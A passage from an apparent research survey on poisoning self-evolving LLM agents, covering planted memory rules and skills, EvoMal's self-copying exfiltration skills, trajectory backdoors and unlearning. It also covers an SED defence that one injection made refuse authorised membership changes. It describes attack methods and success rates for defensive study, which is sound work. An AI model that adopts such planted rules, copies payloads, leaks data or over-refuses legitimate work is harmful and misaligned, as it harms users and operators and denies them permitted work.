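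In the last row, the agent saw the cases but drew no general rule from them, and the attack still succeeded at between two-thirds and nine-tenths of its full rate. An operator who deletes the rule but keeps the cases would therefore leave much of the harm in place, and the agent could write the same rule again the next time it reflects. Deleting the cases but keeping the rule would also fail, because the rule itself would remain. The rule may be easier to find than the cases, though, because it is a single memory entry.

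An LLM auditor cut the attack's success rate on maths only from 59.1% to 40.3%, even though it was instructed to look for special-case rules posing as general principles. Having several agents debate a rule before saving it worked better, reducing the rate to 28.9%. The auditor was more effective against *MemoryGraft*, which plants openly unsafe habits, and cut that attack's success rate from 52.6% to 5.4%.

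The attack worked best when the planted cases were the only material the agent reflected on, and it had little effect when they were a small part of that material. PoisonedEvolution, however, succeeded by poisoning a tenth of the batch.

Wang and colleagues tested persistence by measuring the attack's success rate again after 10, 20 and 50 further questions. In the tool-use tests, the attack still succeeded about 72% of the time after 50 questions, essentially the original rate. They did not remove the cases or the rule, so the result shows only whether later use dilutes the attack.

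### True successes with an added explanation

The *SkillPoison* attack (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the fifteen refunds. The attacker chooses trajectories in which the agent solved the task and a certain habit really did help. They can't change the agent's actions, its answer or the record that the answer was correct, but they can attach notes attributing the success to the habit and describing what would have gone wrong without it. They also pick examples from several types of task so that the habit looks generally useful.

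One of the habits is to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing by comparing their words. This works if the sentences differ only in punctuation or the order of the day and month in a date, but it fails on "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog". Another is to assume that a sentence implies each of its parts. This is often right, but "the lawyer beside the judge slept" does not mean that the judge slept. The third, in programming tasks, is to renumber the rows of a table after changing it, which some tasks require and others rule out.

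Each experiment made a skill from 15 successful trajectories. The attack counted as successful on a test item only if the agent solved the item without the attack, failed it with the attack, and showed signs of the habit when it failed. The first three number columns below are for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the last is for GPT-5.5.

| Skill system and test | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with attack | Attack success | Attack success, GPT-5.5 |
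|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSkill, implied sentences | 94.0% | 24.0% | 73.7% | 34.0% |
| AutoSkill, same meaning | 80.0% | 57.6% | 17.9% | 52.3% |
| AutoSkill, programming | 53.6% | 44.1% | 30.6% | 40.3% |
| *Trace2Skill*, implied sentences | 92.0% | 13.0% | 71.1% | 26.6% |
| *Trace2Skill*, same meaning | 78.6% | 3.8% | 95.7% | 17.2% |
| *Trace2Skill*, programming | 53.6% | 36.0% | 36.6% | 23.8% |

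The 95.7% in the paper's abstract is the highest result from 18 combinations of model, system and test, and the lowest is 11.9%. The drops in accuracy should also be read with caution, because the test of implied sentences included only items on which the habit leads to the wrong answer. An agent with the same skill would do much better on an ordinary mixture of items, so the operator might not notice anything for a while.

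In Zhang and colleagues' ablation, much of the attack's effect came from the notes, although they present the attack as poisoning through successful experience. Without the notes, accuracy under AutoSkill rose from 24.0% to 96.0% on implied sentences and from 57.6% to 90.5% on sentences with the same meaning, both higher than with no attack. On programming, accuracy rose by only about one point, to 45.2%, so the choice of examples seems to have caused most of the damage there.

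That suggests a clean-up that none of the researchers tried. An operator could strip the notes from the logs, discard the skill and extract a new one from the same trajectories. This would keep every true record, and the first two tests suggest that the new skill would often be sound. The programming result suggests that it would sometimes be unsound, and the operator would then need to add examples where the habit fails.

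Zhang and colleagues also report that older attacks rarely work. In a preliminary study, PoisonedEvolution never got its whole target behaviour into a skill in 18 attempts. Nine of those were on *Trace2Skill*, where its designers had succeeded 61.5% of the time. The choice of behaviour may partly explain the failures. In the main comparison, where every attack used the same innocent-looking habits, PoisonedEvolution reached 93.6% on the *Trace2Skill* test of sentence meaning, close to SkillPoison's 95.7%, perhaps because a habit that is often right is easy to teach by either method.

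The experiments varied the number of trajectories, the model and the wording of the notes, but not whether the trajectories remained after extraction. The 95.7% figure for 15 trajectories fell to 73.5% with ten and 23.5% with five, so a skill rebuilt without a few of them might still be harmful. The attacker had chosen all the trajectories in these tests, so it is unclear how well the attack would work if they were mixed with a larger number of ordinary ones.

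### Writing a rule, retrieving it and acting on it

An agent can write a harmful rule that it never uses, or use one on tasks where it happens to be right. The OEP study by Wang and colleagues breaks the chance of a failure on a task $x$ into four parts:

$$P(\text{fail} \mid x) \approx P(r \in M)\, P(r \text{ retrieved} \mid x, M)\, P(m \text{ applied} \mid x, r)\,(1 - S(x, m)).$$

Here $r$ is the harmful rule, $M$ is the agent's memory, and $m$ is the method the rule recommends. $S(x, m)$ is 1 if the method works on task $x$ and 0 if it doesn't. The rule causes harm only if it is in memory, the software retrieves it, the agent follows it, and the method is wrong for the task.

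The published success rates measure different points in this chain. PoisonedEvolution's 91.0% covers only the first factor, whether the rule is present in the skill, so it can't be compared with SkillPoison's 95.7%, which requires a wrong answer. In the OEP tests on maths, agents wrote a harmful rule in 77.4% of cases and the attack succeeded in 59.1%. The first figure alone would overstate the harm, but it includes rules that might do damage on other tasks, which a count of wrong answers would miss.

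An agent is supposed to use its skills, so frequent use is also a poor guide to harm. The SkillPoison study by Zhang and colleagues separately counted the tasks on which a skill visibly influenced the agent. On the *Trace2Skill* test of sentence meaning, a skill did so on 98.6% of tasks with no attack and 98.1% under the study's adaptation of OEP, but that attack succeeded on only 6.2%.

Each stage also needs a different repair. An agent may again retrieve a rule it had stopped retrieving if a new task matches the rule more closely or the software changes how it ranks entries. An agent that retrieves a rule but ignores it may start following it after a change of model. Deletion can reduce only the first factor to zero, and this requires deleting the rule itself, not just its source records.

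If an agent still causes harm in a fresh session, something in storage is responsible, but it could be the derived rule, the original records or both. A fresh-session test therefore can't show whether deleting the records would stop the harm. To find out, an experimenter would have to delete the records and keep the rule, then do the reverse. PoisonedEvolution, the query-only backdoor, OEP and SkillPoison all lack this full comparison. OEP provides part of it with a condition in which agents read the cases without writing a rule, and the result suggests that both the records and the rule can contribute to the harm.

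### A defence that learns to refuse too much

Sometimes a harmful lesson has a single source record, but that record describes a real attack and the operator has good reason to keep it. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (Noor and Jiang, 2026) studies SED, a defence that learns from attacks on the agent it protects. A judge model reads each finished trajectory. If the judge finds harm, a second model writes a security rule and stores it for later tasks.

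The researchers ran an agent in a simulated Slack workspace and hid an instruction in content it would read, telling it to add an outsider to a private channel. When the agent obeyed, SED correctly identified the trajectory as harmful. But SED tended to write a rule against membership changes in general, when the right lesson was to ignore membership requests from untrusted content. The agent then refused to make membership changes even when authorised users asked for them.

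| Condition | Legitimate membership tasks completed | Runs with at least one refusal |
|---|---|---|
| SED without this attack | 50 of 50 | 0 of 10 |
| SED after one such attack | 18 of 50 | 10 of 10 |

A second batch of ten runs gave a completion rate of 52% instead of 36%, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but every run again fell short of the clean result. The comparison is fair because the clean version of SED had also learned from an attack, though not one about membership. Unrelated tasks went as well as before. The original injection failed in all 60 attempts, so the defence looked perfect by the measure that most security teams watch.

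One successful attack was enough to produce the rule, and further ones didn't broaden it. The attack works only if the agent follows the hidden instruction. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 resisted it, so SED had no harmful trajectory to learn from. Five more direct attempts to corrupt SED also failed, including flooding its memory and forging evidence for the judge.

SED can also create harmful lessons without an attacker. Its judge sometimes mistakes legitimate but sensitive work for an attack, and the second model then writes a restrictive rule from it. An operator searching the logs would find no attacker's record. The survey by Chen and colleagues also cites evidence that experience from harmless tasks can make some web-based and embodied agents less safe.

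Noor and Jiang tracked the poisoned rule as the agent went on to do harmless work. The rule stayed in memory, but the agent refused less often. Again, they tested continued use and did not delete anything. Deleting the source trajectory would presumably leave the rule in effect, since SED stores the two separately. Deleting the rule would end the refusals it causes, but it could also make the agent vulnerable again to the original attack, which succeeded on all six attempts when SED had no learned rules.

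A better repair is to narrow the rule. Noor and Jiang tried giving the rule-writing model a legitimate example alongside the harmful one for contrast. They also built a check that runs before SED saves a new rule. It generates eight legitimate requests of the same type, tests whether the rule would block them, and sends an over-broad rule back for rewriting up to twice. Of 25 proposed rules, 15 were already narrow enough, nine were narrow enough after rewriting, and one stayed too broad. Both methods substantially reduced refusals of legitimate requests without allowing the attack to succeed again, but neither eliminated them. An operator could run the same test on an over-broad rule already in memory and edit it, keeping the protection and the record of the attack.

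## EvoMal: malicious skills that the agent copies into new ones

An over-broad security rule stays where the agent saved it, so an operator who finds it can edit it there. A skill library is harder to correct if the agent uses stored skills as templates for new ones, because it may copy a harmful passage from one skill into the next, which can then be a template for another. EvoMal, a 2026 attack on coding agents, exploits this copying. Its designers tested removal by withdrawing the planted skills and following six models through five more rounds of work.

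### Calling a skill and copying it

An agent can call a stored skill, which runs its code unchanged, or read the code as an example when writing a new skill for its current task. If the agent only ever calls a malicious skill, deleting that skill prevents further harm from it. But if the agent has modelled a new skill on it, the harmful code is also in a second file, under a name the agent chose, and still works after the first file is deleted.

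The EvoMal attacker places a few malicious skills in a library that the agent searches for examples. Each contains a payload, which does the harm, and harmless-looking structure that makes the payload look like a required part of the file. An agent that uses the file as a template therefore tends to copy the payload into new skills. In the main tests, the payload collected fake secrets, such as access keys, from the computer and sent them to a server on the same machine that stood in for an outside one.

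They call the result self-poisoning, because the agent itself writes, stores and runs the new malicious skill. The self-poisoning rate is the share of tasks that add a newly written malicious skill to the library. It is the product of two other rates:

$$\text{self-poisoning rate} = \Pr(\text{planted skill retrieved}) \times \Pr(\text{copied} \mid \text{retrieved}).$$

EvoMal persists differently from SkillJack. Ying and colleagues found that SkillJack's skills could outlive their source records, but they did not test whether one skill could give rise to another. The self-copying text that Yang and colleagues studied does multiply, but in its sliding-window form the agent has to keep returning to the attacker's web page, whereas an EvoMal copy needs nothing further from the attacker.

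### Six models in a single round

The researchers added eight malicious skills to a library of 232 clean ones. The agent worked on 153 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues from GitHub that people had checked. For each issue, it had to write a reusable tool. The software retrieved the five closest skills and showed their code as reference text. The agent could not call these skills, so every infection came from copying.

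The software retrieved at least one planted skill on 78.4% of tasks with every model. The models copied the retrieved material on between 25.9% (GPT-OSS) and 53.3% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) of those tasks. The last column of the table shows a comparison using the same eight skills without the inducement or the payload.

| Model | Self-poisoning rate | New malicious skills | Rate with harmless versions planted |
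|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.8% | 64 | 13.7% |
| Devstral | 37.3% | 57 | 11.8% |
| Qwen3 | 36.6% | 56 | 4.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 23.5% | 36 | 2.0% |
| GPT-OSS | 20.3% | 31 | 0.7% |
| MiniMax | 20.3% | 31 | 2.0% |

The attacker planted eight malicious skills, and the libraries ended with 4.9 to 9.0 times that number, including the originals. Nearly every copy also ran and contacted the stand-in server. This is stronger evidence of harm than a judge's opinion of a skill's text, which was the main measure in the SkillJack experiments.

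The last column can't be a count of malicious skills, because those libraries contained none. Elsewhere the paper treats these figures as the rate at which the agent copied harmless helper code. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro saw the payload without any inducement, it copied it on 11.1% of tasks, about as often as it copied harmless code. The inducement raised the rate to 41.8%, and removing its parts one at a time lowered the rate to 28.8%, then 22.2%, and finally 11.1%.

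The type of payload had little effect on the copying rate. When the researchers kept the inducement but replaced the payload with a harmless one that only sent a timestamp, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's copying rate did not change significantly. Harmless test versions of five other kinds of malware also spread at close to each model's usual rate.

The choice of tasks affected the result. The researchers had selected the 153 tasks by keyword because they involved software tools similar to the planted skills. Over all 500 tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate was 25.8%. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set, its rate was 24.6%, while MiniMax's rose to 30.7%, so the ranking of models in the table doesn't hold across task sets.

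An attacker can also write the descriptions of the planted skills to fit one kind of task. The highest rate in the paper, 86.7%, comes from such a test with Qwen3, but that is 13 of only 15 tasks. With harmless versions of the skills, the count was already seven.

Deleting most of the planted skills would only partly protect the agent, even before it had made any copies. With one planted skill, DeepSeek-V4-Pro still poisoned itself on 19.6% of tasks, nearly half the rate with eight. With 16, the rate was 43.1%, only slightly higher than with eight. Additional malicious skills make little difference once the agent reliably finds at least one.

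### Five rounds after the planted skills were removed

To see what happens after a takedown, the researchers let the library change over six rounds, numbered 0 to 5. In each round, the agent worked through all 153 tasks and wrote new skills. The software then randomly dropped half of the skills that the attacker hadn't planted and filled the 116 free places with skills the agent had just written. In one version, the researchers restored the attacker's eight skills in every round. In the other, they removed those skills permanently after round 0, but the agent's copies could stay.

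The paper gives the round-5 rates after removal for Qwen3 and Gemma 4. The other figures below can be worked out from its published copying rates and ratios.

| Model | Round 0, with planted skills | Round 5, after removal | Ratio | Course of the infection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 34.6% | 68% | 1.97 | Grew |
| Gemma 4 | about 25% | 29.4% | 1.19 | Rose slightly |
| Devstral | about 41% | about 37% | 0.92 | Held steady |
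| GPT-OSS | about 16% | about 8% | 0.50 | Declined slowly |
| MiniMax | about 24% | under 1% | 0.03 | Collapsed at once |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | about 35% | under 1% | 0.02 | Collapsed at once |

The ratio is a persistence rate, measured five rounds after the removal. For Qwen3 it is nearly 200%, meaning the agent added malicious skills about twice as often as before the removal. Removal made no visible difference to Qwen3, since its rate with the attacker's skills still in the library was 66.7% in round 5. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate levelled off at about 53% when the planted skills stayed, but the agent almost stopped copying malicious skills when the planted ones were removed.

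Three models thus stayed infected, although the rate for Gemma 4 rose by only about seven tasks in 153. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's starting rate differed by ten tasks between this experiment and the previous one, so Gemma 4 may have held steady, as Devstral did. The increase for Qwen3 is much too large to attribute to this kind of variation.

The experiment would have been stronger with a control library that never contained the attack and went through the same five rounds. The nearest substitute is the earlier run with harmless versions of the skills. Subtracting that run's rates from both figures, as in a corrected persistence rate, changes Qwen3's ratio to about 2.1 and Devstral's to about 0.89, so the main contrast remains.

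Retrieval explains which models recovered better than their tendency to copy does, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro recovered despite having copied more than any other model in the main experiment. Qwen3 and Gemma 4 tended to write general-purpose skills, which kept appearing among the five closest matches for unrelated tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax wrote skills tailored to the issue they were working on. In rounds 1 to 5, the software had 765 opportunities to show each of these two models one of its own infected skills, but never did. It did so between 287 and 741 times for each of the other four models. GPT-OSS was one of those four, but it copied so rarely that its infection shrank anyway.

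The library could still hold malicious skills after the fall to under 1%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had written about 54 infected skills in round 0, and nearly all its new skills entered the next library. Removing the attacker's eight therefore left roughly 50 malicious skills, all dormant. By round 5, random replacement would have removed all but about three of these, but a real library that keeps its old skills would still hold all of them. They could become active again if the agent received different tasks, or if an operator deleted some of the clean skills that ranked above them.

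In their survey, Chen and colleagues read the result as conditional evidence that the attack sustains its own spread under this replacement procedure over five rounds. They do not take it to show that such attacks spread in every agent. That seems right, especially since each round replaced half the library and the EvoMal paper shows only one curve per model.

### A model of the spread

The researchers compare the process to an epidemic. In a branching model, each infected skill gives rise to some average number $R$ of new infected skills in the next round. They calculate it as

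$$R = c \times q \times \phi,$$

where $c$ is the chance that the agent copies an infected skill it has retrieved, $q$ is the number of times per round that the software retrieves that skill, and $\phi$ is the chance that a newly written skill gets a place in the next library. If the library starts with $Z_0$ infected skills, the expected number after $t$ rounds is $Z_0 R^t$.

As an invented example, suppose the agent copies an infected skill 40% of the times it is retrieved, the software retrieves each one five times per round, and three-quarters of new skills enter the library. Then $R = 0.4 \times 5 \times 0.75 = 1.5$, so ten infected skills become 15 after one round and about 76 after five. If the software retrieves each skill only twice per round, $R$ is 0.6, and the ten become six after one round and fewer than one after five. Even when $R$ is above 1, a small infection can die out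 if the software happens not to retrieve the first few copies.

Because the three factors multiply, a model that often copies malicious skills poses no danger if the copies are never retrieved, which fits the removal test well. However, the formula counts only new copies, and half of the older infected skills also stayed in the library each round. In the second example, the number of infected skills would therefore grow by a factor of $0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1$ per round, so the infection would spread slowly even though the formula predicts that it will vanish. In a library with this turnover, the infection grows when $R$ exceeds 0.5.

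The researchers estimated the three factors for each model from the first round and compared the resulting $R$ with the average change in the self-poisoning rate per round:

| Model | Copy rate $c$ | Retrievals $q$ | Survival $\phi$ | Predicted $R$ | Observed change per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.442 | 18.25 | 0.910 | 7.33 | × 1.145 |
| Devstral | 0.517 | 16.68 | 0.760 | 6.55 | × 0.983 |
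| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.450 | 12.30 | 0.995 | 5.51 | × 0.457 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.317 | 18.50 | 0.758 | 4.44 | × 1.035 |
| MiniMax | 0.308 | 5.86 | 0.984 | 1.78 | × 0.496 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.200 | 6.54 | 0.993 | 1.30 | × 0.871 |

The worst error is for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has a predicted $R$ of 5.51 but the steepest decline of all. The error is in $q$, which the researchers measured by adding one infected skill at a time to the original library and counting how many tasks would retrieve it. In this test, a DeepSeek-V4-Pro skill was retrieved about 12 times. In the real experiment, it had to compete for five places with the model's other new skills, many of which matched the same narrow set of tasks, and it was never retrieved. The researchers call this crowding, but they have not tested whether the model's own clean skills pushed the infected ones out.

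They did rule out another explanation, that agents might be less inclined to copy their own skills than the attacker's. The four models that retrieved their own infected skills copied them at 1.01 to 1.44 times the rate for the planted ones. Qwen3 copied its own 63% of the time and the attacker's 44%.

The predictions also fail for models other than DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The predicted $R$ is above 1 for all six models, but the rate clearly grew in only one. Part of the gap between predicted and observed growth is unavoidable, because the rate is a share of tasks and can't exceed 100%. Qwen3's rate started at 34.6%, so it could have grown by a factor of at most 1.24 per round, whatever its true $R$. The mathematical model helps explain why both copying and retrieval matter, but an operator couldn't use these estimates to decide whether a given library would recover.

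$R$ also changes as an infection proceeds. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), which follows attacks that pass between agents through shared files, measures how many agents each infected agent infects. That number fell below 1 as fewer uninfected agents remained. A few agents caused most of the infections, each largely through a single widely read file. EvoMal's infections were also uneven, and three of the eight planted skills accounted for 62% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's copies. An operator with limited time should therefore start with the skills that the software retrieves most often.

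### Faster turnover of the library

In tests with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the researchers also varied the share of the library that the software replaced after each round. At 25%, the self-poisoning rate fell back to its single-round level. At 50%, it rose to about 53% and levelled off. At 75%, it reached 60.1% and was still rising in round 5. The paper describes this as a transition from decay to a self-sustaining infection.

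However, the planted skills almost certainly stayed in place during the sweep. The paper does not specify this, but the 53% at half replacement matches the run in which the attacker's skills were reinserted every round. After removal, the figure for the same model and setting fell to under 1%. An infection that receives eight fresh malicious skills each round isn't self-sustaining, so the sweep shows only that faster turnover amplifies an ongoing attack.

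The branching formula doesn't explain the last step either. In the removal test at 50% replacement, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's $\phi$ was already 0.995, so a higher replacement rate could hardly raise it. A more likely cause is that faster replacement leaves fewer of the original clean skills to compete for retrieval. In a separate single-round test, cutting the clean library from 232 skills to 64 raised the rate from 41.8% to 60.1%.

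The effect of faster turnover after a takedown remains unknown. Faster turnover would discard old infected skills sooner but also make more room for new copies.

### A warning in the system prompt

Ordinary screening does poorly against the copies. A blocklist of all the planted skills' names caught none of the 275 infected skills that the six models wrote, because the agent had given them new names. A standard code scanner caught 85%, but only 7% after the researchers changed how the payload sent its data. Two classifier models caught 2% and 11%, and the second also flagged 43% of the agent's clean skills.

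One filter kept the library clean by rejecting infected skills just before the software saved them. But the agent had already run the new code by then, and 49 of 153 payloads had contacted the server.

The researchers' own defence, the counter-prompt, is a few lines in the system prompt warning the agent that retrieved code may falsely present some parts as mandatory. It tells the agent not to copy such parts unless the task needs them. With the warning, the self-poisoning rate in the main attack fell to 1.8% or less for every model on both benchmarks, and no payload contacted the server. The highest rate across all the variations was 6.7%, or one task out of 15.

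The warning seems to work because of its specific instruction. Shortened and reworded versions kept the rate below 1%, but a general reminder to be careful left it at about 30%. When the researchers disguised the inducement in several new ways, the warning still kept the rate no higher than 1.3%. They did not test an attacker who had read the exact warning and tuned the inducement against it.

The warning also makes agents less willing to reuse harmless code. DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied benign helpers in 13.7% of tasks without the warning and 2.0% with it. No model finished significantly fewer tasks, but Chen and colleagues point out that a task counted as finished if the agent merely submitted a solution within 15 steps. Nobody checked whether the solutions were correct, so the warning could have made them worse without changing the number of finished tasks.

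It is also less clear how much the warning would help after an infection. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's round-5 rate after removal was 0.7% with the warning, but it was about as low without it. A test on Qwen3 would be more informative, ideally with the warning added only after its library had filled with infected skills. The warning acts when the agent reads retrieved code, so it would probably slow further copying there too. It would not delete the infected skills, though, and an agent that can call stored skills could still run them directly.

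### Signed skills and a quarantine

The second defence changes the library itself. A trusted curator signs every skill the agent may retrieve and records it in a log that only the curator can extend. Skills the agent writes go into a separate quarantine, which the retrieval software does not search. In the branching model, this reduces $q$ to practically zero for every agent-written skill, however readily the model copies.

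A mathematical proof supports this defence, but there are no measured success rates. The proof assumes that the agent can't forge signatures or get the curator to sign skills the agent wrote, that quarantined skills stay quarantined, and that their text can't reach the model by another route, such as an error message or a memory summary. Under these conditions, the infection stops spreading once the planted skills are gone. If the attacker keeps getting malicious skills signed, the agent will still copy and run those, but the copies can't produce further copies.

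An agent under this rule can no longer build on its own experience, which is the purpose of a self-evolving agent. One compromise is to let the curator review quarantined skills and release the good ones. The defense would then depend on the curator's error rate, which the detectors' results suggest could be high.

Chen and colleagues also note that the quarantine keeps infected skills from being retrieved again but does not repair them. An operator could still use it after an attack by moving every unsigned skill out of the searchable library, without identifying which ones are infected. The agent would lose all its useful skills along with the harmful ones until someone had reviewed them.

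## Poison trained into model weights

An operator can quarantine a suspect skill because it is a separate file, but fine-tuning a model on the agent's trajectories spreads each lesson across the weights. The training program shows the model what the agent had in its context at each logged step, then adjusts the weights so that the logged action becomes more likely. For each batch of examples, the adjustment is

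$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \nabla L_t(\theta_t),$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for all the weights before the adjustment, $L_t$ measures the model's error on the batch, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. One poisoned trajectory shifts a very large number of weights by tiny amounts, and every later adjustment builds on the result. Deleting the trajectory from the training file afterwards therefore affects only later training runs.

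### How few poisoned trajectories it takes

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, planted backdoors in agents by poisoning their training trajectories. The agent works normally until it reads a certain trigger text, then sends the user's private data to an outside server. The tests covered a shop assistant that uses tools and an agent that browses the web. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

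| Agent | Poisoned samples | Share of training data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop assistant | 40 | 1% | 0% |
| Shop assistant | 80 | 2% | 1.0% |
| Shop assistant | 100 | 2.5% | 97.1% |
| Shop assistant | 200 | 5% | 99.7% |
| Web browsing | 225 | 0.5% | Above zero |
| Web browsing | 454 | 1% | 99.1% |

The jump between 80 and 100 samples is so steep that it may partly reflect chance differences between training runs, so 80 samples cannot be assumed safe. Larger models were no more resistant. With 5% poison, versions of the shop assistant with 14 and 32 billion parameters also leaked data about 99.7% of the time.

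An attacker can poison a model's weights without access to the training data. Developers often have a strong "teacher" agent collect trajectories and then train a smaller "student" on them. Boisvert and colleagues hid instructions in a tool's output or a web page that the teacher would read. The teacher followed them, and its trajectories went into the training set. With 5% of the samples poisoned this way, a student trained as a shop assistant leaked data every time it read the same text. With 2.3% poisoned, a student trained as a web agent did so 91.7% of the time. Before fine-tuning, the students had followed the instructions 17% and 41% of the time, respectively, though a student fine-tuned on clean trajectories would be a closer control. Taking down the original page would not change the student, which could encounter the same text on any other page.

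The shop assistant's task success also rose from 22.6% to 43.8% with the poisoned training, so a developer tracking that number would see an improvement.

### Filtering and further clean training

Boisvert and colleagues tested four guardrail models, which classify content as safe or unsafe, on the teacher's trajectories. On the web data, the best one caught 69.3% of the poisoned samples and flagged no clean ones. Removing what it caught would leave about 380 of the 1,242 poisoned samples (the paper gives 372), more than the 225 at which the backdoor first appeared. On the shop data, the best guardrail caught only 20.8% of the poisoned samples and flagged half of the clean ones. Discarding everything it flagged would raise the poisoned share from 5% to nearly 8%. These estimates are calculated from the detection rates, not taken from models trained on the filtered data.

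Later clean training didn't remove the behaviour either. The researchers began with a shop assistant whose training data was 50% poisoned and a web agent whose training data was 25% poisoned. After further fine-tuning on 1,000 to 5,000 clean samples, the shop assistant still leaked data more than 90% of the time. The web agent still leaked every time after training on a clean version of its original data.

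These models had seen far more poison than an attack needs, which may have made the backdoor harder to remove. But the backdoor also survived a test of reinforcement learning that started from the 5% model. The agent practised 200 clean tasks and received a reward only for completing them. After three passes, its task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack success rate barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. The clean tasks never included the trigger, so the training never penalised the malicious response.

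An attacker can also prepare a backdoor for later clean training. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes a method that adjusts a backdoored software-engineering agent beforehand so that the backdoor is more compatible with the updates from that training.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a more hopeful result from a two-step repair. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and a harmless response, hoping to displace the attacker's, and then trains the model to unlearn the second one. Across 115 experiments, the planting erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and the unlearning removed almost all of the rest. When the experimenters installed up to four backdoors together, fine-tuning erased only about 36%. Even then, removing one known backdoor also removed 52 of the 60 others. *Backdoor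 Unlearning Generalization* (2026) likewise suggests that a defender may not have to remove each backdoor separately. As with poisoned memories, though, an operator who doesn't know the trigger can't easily check whether the backdoor is gone.

### Retraining, reverting and unlearning

Retraining from scratch completely removes the influence of poisoned data only if all of that data is found and excluded. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that any poison left in the data will train the same backdoor into the new model.

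The usual objection to this kind of exact removal is that it takes too much computation. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes both this removal and SISA as infeasible for large language models. SISA divides the training data into parts and saves intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights), so that a deletion requires retraining only the affected part. The objection is much weaker for an agent that a company fine-tuned on a few thousand trajectories, because the company can return to the checkpoint from before the fine-tuning and repeat only that step.

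Reverting to an earlier checkpoint without retraining is faster still, but the operator loses everything useful the model has learned since and has to know when the first poisoned example entered training. If an attacker supplied trajectories over several months, a checkpoint from last week may already contain the backdoor. Reverting also can't help if the base model came with a backdoor. Some developers keep the fine-tuned changes in a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights added to an unchanged base model. Unless someone has merged the two, removing the adapter has the same effect as reverting.

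The third option, approximate unlearning, further adjusts the current model's weights to try to make it behave roughly as if it had never been trained on the deleted examples. It is meant to take less computation than retraining and to keep the useful learning that reversion would discard.

### Unlearning when every poisoned example is known

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods under generous conditions, giving each the complete list of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing used in the original training. The tests used ResNet-18, which classified images, and a 355-million-parameter GPT-2, which classified film reviews. Some of the poison lowered overall accuracy, some caused errors on chosen images, and some caused a trigger word in a review to change its classification. The researchers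 also added random noise to some training examples, which did no harm but left a measurable trace in the model.

The table shows the image classifier's accuracy after attacks meant to lower it. Retraining without the poison gave 89.2%.

| Treatment | 750 poisoned images | 1,000 | 1,250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 77.2% | 69.6% |
| Further training on the clean data | 87.7% | 87.6% | 86.7% |
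| SCRUB (imitate the old model except on the poison) | 85.5% | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| Further training of the last layers only | 71.2% | 72.7% | 63.8% |
| Retraining the last layers from scratch | 49.9% | 50.7% | 43.3% |
| Gradient ascent (reverse the training on the poison) | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Further training on clean data repaired most of this damage, while gradient ascent reduced the ten-class classifier to chance accuracy. SCRUB recovered about three-quarters of the lost accuracy in the worst case, according to the paper's own figures, although its text describes the method as a complete failure against this attack.

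The trigger-word attack is closer to a backdoor in an agent, and no method removed its poison from GPT-2. Further clean training, the best method in the table, typically failed against this kind of targeted attack, even though overall accuracy stayed high. Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they tested on simpler models. The first is that poisoned examples move the weights further than ordinary examples do, so there is more to undo. The second is that poisoned examples move the weights in a direction nearly at right angles to the direction clean examples move them, so clean training doesn't push the weights back.

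A common audit did not detect these failures. It uses the model's error on an example to guess whether that example was in the training data, and by this test most of the methods seemed to work. The noise test instead measures how strongly the model still depends on the added noise, and a score of zero means complete removal. One method reduced the size of the score only from 0.346 to 0.234, so about two-thirds of the dependence remained.

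The result dates from 2024, and the models were small even then. Later work mostly supports its cautious conclusion. *MUBox* (2025), also using ResNet-18, found that success varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers use the word "unlearning" too loosely, still cites the 2024 tests as evidence that existing methods often leave poisoned behaviour in place. The decontamination results are the clearest sign of progress, but they cover different attacks on different models, so they don't overturn the earlier negative results.

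Operators seldom have the full list of poisoned examples. According to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), existing methods deteriorate quickly when the operator has identified less than 80% of the corrupted data. In a test with 100 poisoned images in one standard dataset, the paper's own method, RELOAD, restored high accuracy on poisoned images with only 10% identified. On another dataset, a method that needs more computation did better. According to *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (2025), earlier work had found only one method, SSD, that could remove poison using a partial list. SSD was among the eight methods that Pawelczyk and colleagues tested, and it failed against their stronger attacks even with the complete list.

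### How weights and memory can restore each other

Even a successful repair of the weights can fail later if the agent's external memory still holds the content removed from them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Unlearning*, call this backflow, and it can run in both directions. If the shop deletes every record and skill with the false refund rule but keeps the fine-tuned model, the model still skips approval, the refund goes through, and the agent saves the episode as a new memory. If the shop instead repairs the model but overlooks the digest, the agent reads and follows the false rule there, and the next round of fine-tuning trains on the result.

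Synchronized Backflow Unlearning (SBU) cleans the memory before the weights, so that the weight step doesn't train on content that the memory step was meant to delete. To clean the memory, SBU adds the target records to a blocklist that retrieval checks, follows recorded links to summaries and other derived items, and deletes the records with their embeddings. The formal definition removes every derived item linked to a deleted record, but the described procedure keeps items that also have other sources, which could be risky if one of those sources was poisoned.

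SBU then trains the weights to minimise

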